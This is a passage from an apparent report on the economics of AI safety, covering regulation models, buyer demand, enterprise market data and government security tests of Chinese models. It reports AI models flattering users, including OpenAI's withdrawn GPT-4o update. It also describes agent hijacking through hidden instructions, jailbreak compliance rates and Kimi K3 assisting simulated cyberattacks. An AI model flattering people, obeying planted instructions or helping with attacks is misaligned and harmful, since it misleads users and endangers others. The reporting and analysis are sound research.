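| A subsidy pays half the provider's training costs | 225 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Auditing the provider or subsidising its training doesn't make the product safer in this example, because each firm reduces its own training by the same amount. It does reduce waste, because the provider can do the work more cheaply for everyone. To increase the effective total, auditors would have to require more than 400 units of training from the provider, the level at which its training alone meets the firms' target.

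The conclusions change when the firms add no safety training of their own. Subsidising the provider or requiring it to do more then makes the product safer, while a small subsidy to the firms has no effect. An application company with little data or expertise may well be in this position, because training is so expensive for it that it aims for a low level of safety. A regulator would therefore need to know whether application companies do safety training before choosing whom to regulate.

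Strict standards and heavy fines reduce profits, so firms may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money, although Tsoy suggests that taxes on the same companies could pay for part of a subsidy to the provider. He assumes perfect enforcement throughout, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to ensure compliance.

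In his analysis, shifting part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider doesn't change how much either side invests, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability does encourage training when training can prevent the accidents. When it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, which reduces the gain from making the product safer.

### When a weak standard makes products less safe

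In Tsoy's analysis, a standard below the firms' own target has no effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that such a standard can do harm. They model a generalist, which creates an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The two agree how to divide the revenue, then the generalist invests in safety, and then the specialist adds to that investment.

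In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split revenue evenly, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

If the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.0049, and the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the law. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the companies choose the revenue split again under the new rule and the generalist takes 88 percent, but safety is still 0.49.

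That is a small loss, but their formulas allow larger ones. With an even revenue split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the legal minimum, so a standard of 0.38 would make the product about 24 percent less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard backfires this way. They also solved 49,686 cases in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Standards backfired there too, when they were just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist.

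Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on an informal promise, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25, which would cut the generalist's profit to 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

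Tsoy attributes the backfiring effect to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of competition between application companies. The effect also depends on how the second company responds when the first cuts back on safety. Without regulation, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same amount of safety however safe the generalist's model is, so a generalist that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. A legal minimum protects the generalist from some of that loss because the specialist must make up the difference. The application companies in Tsoy's model already make up the difference without regulation, so a weak standard gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

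Real companies could behave either way. A bank with its own testing team might insist on a fixed level of safety, while a small developer might run the same few checks on whatever model it buys. Weak standards for applications are more dangerous if most companies resemble the small developer.

### Strict expectations for large companies

Tsoy and Laufer and colleagues assume a fixed set of companies in the market. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) instead study how public expectations of safety affect a newcomer's chance of entering. The effect they find depends on the alignment tax, which is the money, speed or usefulness that a company gives up to make an AI system safer.

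In one formal model, each company's AI is a linear regression, a simple method of fitting predictions to data. Each company uses some of its data to teach the most useful answers and the rest to teach the safest ones. The established company must meet a stricter safety requirement to avoid damaging its reputation, so its answers are less useful than they could be, even with unlimited data. A newcomer under less scrutiny can concentrate on usefulness and overtake the established company with limited data.

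The amount of data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the amount the established company has. In a middle range, doubling the established company's data increases what the newcomer needs by only about 68 percent, assuming a rate of improvement estimated from language models. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing. The newcomer needs more data when its safety requirement is closer to the established company's, or when the safest answer is more often also the most useful one.

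Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons why newcomers might face less scrutiny. Some regulation applies only to models trained with a lot of computing power, and the public is less likely to discover failures in a product with few users. Both are plausible, though a newcomer selling to hospitals might face close scrutiny from its first customer.

In this model, a newcomer succeeds by offering better performance, even if its product is less safe. Strict expectations for large companies can therefore make the market more competitive while sending business to companies with weaker safeguards. This danger is smaller for the accidents Tsoy studies, because a firm that buys a less safe model has to pay for those accidents.

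### Rival providers, open-weight models and races

Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, but he also sketches a market with several. Firms could negotiate lower fees by threatening to switch, but safety investment would stay the same. A rival provider changes how a firm and its current provider divide the gain from using AI, but not how much another unit of safety training adds to that gain. This result requires switching to cost firms something, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until none made a profit.

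The availability of an open-weight model also strengthens the firms' bargaining position. A firm that uses one must do all the extra safety training itself. In the first example, it would still reach its target of 20 units but spend more. In the example where training is cheap for the provider, effective training would fall from 24.7 units to 20. These results apply only to firms that want a safe product, not to someone who chooses an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

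Regulation may affect how open developers choose to be. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, but withholds the exemption from products that make money. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a public subsidy can move an established provider from a competitive strategy labelled "dominate" to one labelled "defend", or from "defend" to "harvest". Tsoy's sketch doesn't allow for such changes.

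Tsoy's sketch also gives no provider an advantage for launching first. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn about companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If competition has that effect, more providers could mean less safety, whereas in Tsoy's sketch they only reduce fees.

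The working paper also considers a government-sponsored competitor. According to the university's Harris School of Public Policy, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could develop the technology more safely and encourage private companies to be more cautious.

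## What buyers say and what users choose in surveys and experiments

Tsoy's model assumes that a company knows how much its AI system's mistakes cost it and how much it could reduce them with more safety work. Real buyers often know neither. People may also say they want safe AI and then choose something else, so it helps to compare what they say with what they choose when they have to give something up.

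### What companies can find out before they buy

Uncertainty about risk is a major reason why large companies hold back from AI, according to Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin's *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). They describe the purchaser's decision with a formula for risk-adjusted value (RAV):

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return could vary), and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty.

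Suppose one AI system would save a company $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $800,000, and a better-documented system would save $900,000, with a standard deviation of $400,000. A cautious bank with a λ of 1 values the two at $200,000 and $500,000, so it buys the documented one. A start-up with a λ of 0.1 values them at $920,000 and $860,000, so it buys the first, as would any company with a λ below 0.25. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that λ falls during periods of hype, which would make companies least willing to pay for predictability when they are most eager to buy.

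In this formula, better information can make a product more valuable without changing it. If an audit convinces the bank that the results will vary less than it feared, σ falls and the bank will pay more. Moreira Tomei and colleagues therefore want developers to publish standard disclosures about, for example, how a model should behave and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave.

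But E(X) includes only the company's own returns unless the company deliberately adds other people's losses, so disclosing that a model readily helps write ransomware would barely change the bank's calculation.

Gertz and Kilcrease claim that purchasers can't use model cards to compare products. They add that outside evaluations don't solve this problem, because independent testers such as Epoch AI and METR write mainly for researchers and safety specialists. They did not test the claim about model cards by giving purchasers two cards and asking which product was riskier. The claim is still plausible, and one well-documented case suggests that the problem goes beyond the cards' format.

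In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company publishes cards about its safety tests for big launches, but made no special announcement of this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It adds that the release notes contained too little about the changes. The model had also done well on OpenAI's standard tests, so a buyer who had read everything the company published would have had no warning.

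Buyers who can't judge a product can protect themselves in other ways. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that some suppliers promise to cover customers' losses without limit to keep up sales. Such a promise reduces a customer's need to judge the product, but it helps only with losses the customer would otherwise have to pay. Gertz and Kilcrease expect some large companies to run AI in-house to protect sensitive data, even if that means giving up the most capable models. These companies would be giving up capability mainly for their own security.

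This evidence does not show how purchasers rank safety against price and capability. Moreira Tomei and colleagues rely on existing research and case studies, and Gertz and Kilcrease rely on interviews. Gertz and Kilcrease also cite US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18 percent of businesses were using AI, and they suspect that cautious legal and cybersecurity teams are part of the reason. But the figure could also be this low because most businesses had found no use for AI.

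A survey of buyers could settle some of this, but its wording would matter a lot. A manager who picks "security" from a list of obstacles may be worried about leaked client records, hackers attacking the company through its AI system, or strangers misusing the same model. Only the last is mainly a danger to outsiders. The sponsor matters too, because a company that sells security software benefits from a finding that customers worry about security.

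### Worried citizens and ordinary customers

The American public is uneasy about AI. Gertz and Kilcrease cite a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. They also report that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 7 percent expected it to increase them.

These answers are weak evidence of demand for safer products. Someone who fears for her job has no particular reason to pay for a model that refuses to help with malware. Respondents can also agree that the risks are greater than the benefits without giving anything up. To learn whether people would accept slower progress in return for safety, a pollster would have to name what they'd lose, such as getting a medical treatment two years sooner.

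People can consistently support AI safety rules without being willing to pay more for a safer product. A person who fears AI-assisted cyberattacks gains little by choosing a safer chatbot but would gain from a law that bound every developer, so she can sensibly vote for the law and buy the cheaper chatbot. Polls like these are better evidence of support for regulation than of what customers will pay for, and even that support may have little effect. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that Americans have viewed social media companies mostly negatively for years without getting substantial new regulation.

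### What people say they would pay

Experiments that put a price on protection against misuse are hard to find and may not exist. The closest evidence concerns privacy, where the customer who pays is also the person protected. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited them through the online panel Prolific and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users.

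Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could reject both. The plans differed in price, in whether people would review the customer's conversations, in whether the company would train its models on those conversations, and in whether answers would contain sponsored content. This method is called a discrete-choice experiment. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies the method to ethical principles for AI and argues that it gives more reliable results than other ways of asking people what they prefer, because it makes them weigh one feature against another.

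Zou converts the choices into dollars by comparing the effect of a feature with the effect of price. A promise of no human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar a month made them about 1 point less likely. From this ratio, Zou estimates that the promise was worth $11.20 a month. The same method gives $6.46 for no sponsored answers and $2.97 for no training on conversations. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for no human review rose to $15.24.

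These sums are large given that only 18 percent of the same people had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80 percent said they were concerned about the use of their data. Zou acknowledges that her dollar values come from hypothetical choices. Her estimates also leave out the occasions when people rejected both plans, so they describe only people who would take some plan.

Zou attributes the gap between concern and action to ignorance. About 60 percent of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The survey asked about five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting history, and those who did know used an average of 0.34 more of them. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools, about the same difference as having an employer who restricts AI use. But people determined to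 protect their data may be more likely to look up the policy, so their knowledge may be partly a result of their caution. Zou's statistical model also explains only 18 percent of the variation in how many tools people use.

In the survey's trust ranking, 59 percent of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of all respondents and Claude for 7 percent. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 percent of its users, but for only 41 percent of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it chose to use it. Even if experience does create trust, users mostly learn about frequent failures such as wrong answers, and learn nothing about how well the model resists someone planning an attack.

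Trust may bring in customers without raising the price they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand over to AI agents, each additional unit of trust raised the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by 52 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 60 percent. Among people who would pay something, trust had no clear effect on the amount. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work but only $2 for mental health and emotional support. If people will pay so little for emotional support, a company offering it may depend on advertising and therefore need to keep users engaged.

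### When protecting yourself takes effort

People who say they value privacy often give it up for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied this pattern through a project that distributed Bitcoin to 3,108 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). To store the currency, each student had to choose among online wallets that offered different degrees of privacy.

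*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), the published version of a study by Athey, Catalini and colleagues, reports that consumers who say they care about privacy readily give up their data for convenience or small incentives, or when shown reassuring but irrelevant information. Athey told Stanford News in 2017 that people generally don't seem willing to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", although they express frustration at losing it.

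The students were protecting their own data. People who won't make a small effort to protect themselves seem unlikely to make a larger one to protect strangers from an attack that an AI model might assist. The result also makes disclosure less promising as a remedy for consumers, since many may ignore a warning that takes any effort to act on. The effect of irrelevant information is perhaps more worrying, because a developer might win customers with reassuring statements about safety that have no bearing on the risk.

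The experiment gives some reason for optimism, because people who go along with whatever is easiest should accept a safe default about as readily as an unsafe one. A developer that turns on monitoring for everyone doesn't need each customer to value it, as long as it doesn't annoy them enough to leave. Criminals are the exception, because they have a strong reason to look for a product without the safeguard. The students in the experiment were choosing a free Bitcoin wallet, and their situation differed from that of a bank's purchasing department, which has specialists to read the terms.

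### Do users want to be flattered?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Users may enjoy this form of misalignment, so it is a hard test of the theory that customers will pay to avoid misaligned products.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51 percent of the time.

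They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how far the flattering replies moved the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

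| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In each experiment, flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, and they liked it better. They also trusted the flattering source more. They trusted replies less when they believed an AI rather than a human had written them, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such descriptions about equally common for the flattering and the critical chatbot.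 A customer who wants honest advice could therefore choose flattery by mistake and be pleased with it, which would make this information asymmetry hard to correct.

The other person in the quarrel has no part in the sale. When participants wrote to this person, 75 percent of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the flattering one. So the product that pleased its user more may have left somebody else worse off. Cheng and colleagues did not track what participants later did or ask the other people involved, who were imaginary in two of the experiments. A missing apology is also very different from a cyberattack, where the user may intend the harm.

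The experiments probably overstate how much people want flattery. In the live chat, the flattering chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other chatbot to treat it as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants who preferred the flattering chatbot might have liked a balanced one even more. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral chatbot, but say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also only rated how likely they were to return, without having to pay for another conversation or choose between the two chatbots.

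*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,510 Americans recruited in March 2026. Each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how much tax an imaginary person owed. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one told to make them feel confident in that leaning.

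Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and the answer took effect for a random 1 percent of them. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

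The two studies can both be right. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot of it. People may prefer moderate agreement to either extreme, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users prefer. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery. If they are right, competition will leave chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now. The studies also used different settings, and a person may want support in a quarrel with a friend but not need it when working out a stranger's tax bill.

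Conlon and Schwardmann also found that chatting with the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they asked for predictions, 82 percent had expected the chats to push people further toward those leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery.

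That is reassuring about users, but much less so about anyone else. Some of the decisions affected other people, such as how much money to give to a stranger, but the main result is about how far apart participants' choices were. If a chat makes generous people give a little less and stingy people a little more, their choices move closer together even if the strangers receive the same total.

### The GPT-4o update

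OpenAI ran into the same problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. The scores come from several reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

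A made-up example shows how such a signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, had a similar effect by weakening the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

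Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the model. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts. It trusted the users' response and went ahead with the release.

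OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It was flattering people, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

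The episode is evidence against relying on users' immediate approval, which helped make the model flattering and then helped the update pass testing. But OpenAI withdrew the update soon after releasing it to everyone, partly in response to user feedback. Flattery is easy for users to notice. An update that made the model slightly more useful to criminals might have pleased users just as much, and their ratings would not have revealed the problem, because people who receive scam emails written with ChatGPT can't rate the responses that produced them.

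OpenAI's launch rules were stricter about misuse than its users' ratings can explain. At the time, the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress. Customer demand would predict the opposite priorities. Fear of regulation, concern for its reputation or its staff's convictions could explain why OpenAI put misuse first.

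After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. To keep that promise, it will sometimes have to withhold a version its users prefer.

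## What firms and consumers buy, in market data

A purchase is better evidence of demand than a survey answer because the customer spent money. But the purchase doesn't show which part of the product the customer wanted. A company may buy the model with the strongest safeguards only because it writes the best code.

### How much enterprises buy, and from whom

Some data put business use of AI well above the Census Bureau's 18 percent. Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, tracks spending at more than 50,000 US businesses. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic περνά μπροστά από την OpenAI στις δαπάνες επιχειρήσεων για AI* (2026) reports that 50.6 percent of them were paying for AI in April. Ramp's customers may be keener on new technology than most companies.

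In its annual report on enterprise AI, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates that by September enterprises were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, up from $33 billion a year earlier. These totals are rough. Menlo Ventures (2025) had put the 2025 figure at $37 billion, and the difference may come from a change in what the firm counts. Still, if corporate caution is holding back adoption, as Gertz and Kilcrease suspect, it hasn't kept total spending low.

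Sources differ on which developer is ahead. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, puts Anthropic first, with 55 percent of what enterprises spend on access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, surveyed chief information officers and found OpenAI first, with 56 percent of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that OpenAI also led when the technology site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to build AI agents.

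| Data | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, September 2026 | Share of enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| a16z, officers' forecast for 2026 | Share of all model spending | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Share of businesses paying the company | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Share naming it their main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |

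Each investor's survey favours the company that investor backed, which is a reason to be wary of both. The figures also measure different things. For example, a business can pay both developers, spend most of its money on Claude for programming, and build its customer service agent with OpenAI's tools. Ramp's data come from actual payments and show Anthropic slightly ahead in the number of business customers.

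### Why Anthropic grew

Anthropic's growth is the best commercial evidence for Dario Amodei's claim that safety attracts customers. In June 2023, 0.03 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic. The share was 7.9 percent in April 2025 and 34.4 percent in April 2026. Over that year, Anthropic gained customers much faster than OpenAI.

Coding ability explains the timing of Anthropic's growth better than its concern for safety, which it was already promoting in 2023, when almost nobody in Ramp's data was buying. InfoCom describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as central to the later growth. Enterprises now spend $34 billion a year on AI coding products, about 44 percent of their spending on AI applications. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies hold 70 percent of that market. Menlo estimates that coding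 agents from the model developers grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

An earlier change in market share fits the same explanation. Willison (2024) quotes a Menlo survey in which 46 percent of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than cited price or performance. Yet Anthropic's share doubled from 12 to 24 percent that year, and one reason Menlo gave was that some enterprises had switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the most capable model.

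Claude is expensive, so low prices can't explain why firms buy it. Uber's chief technology officer said that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, mainly on the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, lists rising costs, a shortage of computing power and per-token pricing as the main threats to Anthropic's position, but doesn't list a rival with better safeguards.

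Selling through cloud partners as well as directly probably helped Anthropic, because a customer may be able to add Claude to a contract its lawyers have already approved. But a large sales channel evidently isn't enough when customers prefer another model. Google owns one of the three largest cloud businesses, yet its share of enterprise API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year.

Enterprises may still value safety in ways these data don't show. Some of what buyers call coding ability may be good alignment, such as a tendency to follow instructions. Safety could also be an entry requirement. If a bank's security team first rejects unsafe suppliers and its engineers then choose the best coding model from the rest, safety has affected the sale without creating a visible difference between the suppliers the engineers compare.

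Many buyers seem to lack such a team or to ignore it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now advises companies, said few organisations spend substantial money on AI security. CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy* reports her account of a client whose AI agent was flooding customers with notifications. The client couldn't switch it off without losing a critical function.

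Customers also rarely switch suppliers. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 percent of teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, BigDATAwire reports. An AI developer with a poor safety record might therefore lose new business long before it lost existing customers.

### The market for Chinese open-weight models

The growth of Chinese open-weight models is a more direct test. These models cost much less than leading US models, and government testers have reported that several are less secure. If enterprises value security highly, few should be willing to switch.

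Gertz and Kilcrease cite an estimate that open-weight models hold about 30 percent of the model market and cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. In Menlo's newer figures for US enterprises, open-weight models account for 19 percent of tokens used but only 4 percent of spending. A year earlier, they accounted for 11 percent of tokens and 6 percent of spending. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the average price per million tokens is $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, a difference of about 81 percent. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens would account for about 4 percent of spending, which is consistent with Menlo's figures.

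Chinese developers receive 89 percent of what US enterprises spend on open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi has 61 percent, DeepSeek 15 percent and Zhipu's GLM 11 percent, while Meta's Llama, the most popular US open-weight model, has 7 percent. The open-weight market is small, so the Chinese developers' 89 percent share amounts to about 3.6 percent of US enterprises' total spending on models.

Chinese models look much stronger on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. They processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter serves developers and doesn't represent US use as a whole, as 一色 (2026) points out in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*. Some commentators have still treated such figures as a measure of the whole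 market. One of them, aicentral, wrote in *The Undercut* in July that Chinese models had captured nearly half of US enterprise AI traffic, which can hardly be right if open-weight models from every country account for 19 percent of it.

Some US companies have switched to Chinese models. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) describes two of them. One is Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, which had been spending more on AI each month than on payroll. In June 2026 it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and reported that its costs fell by about 95 percent. The new model completed requests as often as the old one, with slightly longer delays.

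Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers. It moved routine jobs such as code review and document summaries away from the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models, and cut its AI spending by nearly half while its AI use kept growing. Coinbase is a listed company that holds other people's money, so it ought to be a cautious customer. It may have tested the models' security thoroughly, but the published results are about cost.

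Harpreet Arora of Vercel, which hosts software for developers, told CNBC that customers had begun sending any task that didn't need the best model to the cheapest one that was good enough. Price isn't the only factor, though. DeepSeek raised the API prices of its latest flagship models in August, yet use of its V4.1 Flash model rose 60 percent in one week of October, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

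Other customers have used a Chinese model without knowing it. In March 2026 Cursor announced Composer 2, a new coding model. Within a day, a developer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's network traffic, and the company confirmed that it had started from the Chinese model. Until then, buyers who wanted to avoid Chinese models would not have known to avoid Composer 2. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that failing to disclose the use of Kimi had been a mistake. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5 in May, disclosed it, and charged about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

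### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss is open-weight, so the comparison was not purely between open and closed models.

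One set of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a code repository. The agent may then send its user's data to the attacker or run malicious software. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using US models to follow such instructions. This is a danger to the buyer, and it matters more as agents do more of the work. According to Menlo, agents now generate 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

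Another set concerned jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the US models, so the figures depend on which results one counts. Jailbreaking would mostly harm people other than the model's users.

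The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it, and CAISI's report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", as South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes. CAISI might therefore have chosen tests on which foreign models do badly. The comparison may also have been uneven, because CAISI could run DeepSeek's published weights itself but could access GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through services whose operators may add protections. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent.

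CAISI's claim about cost is harder to reconcile with the market. It found that one US model was on average 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, whereas Lindy says it saved about 95 percent by switching to DeepSeek. These findings can both be true, because Lindy compared different models nine months after CAISI did and was leaving one of the most expensive suppliers.

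In May 2026 CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading US ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3. One test measured how far each model got towards taking over a computer, using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The other simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table's results come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

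| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to full control | 20 of 41 | None | None |
| Average progress through the network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

The testers had switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from helping with either task. The table's comparison is therefore misleading for a criminal, because the stronger US models may refuse to help. Kimi K3 will try, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses if someone gave it initial access to their networks.

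A buyer can learn only a limited amount from this. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* that the US models are unnamed, so a company can't tell whether it already uses one of them. The simulated network also had no active defenders. And although NIST says that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, the published figures for Kimi K3 concern its ability to attack others, not whether it is safe to use.

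### What a company can fix by running a model itself

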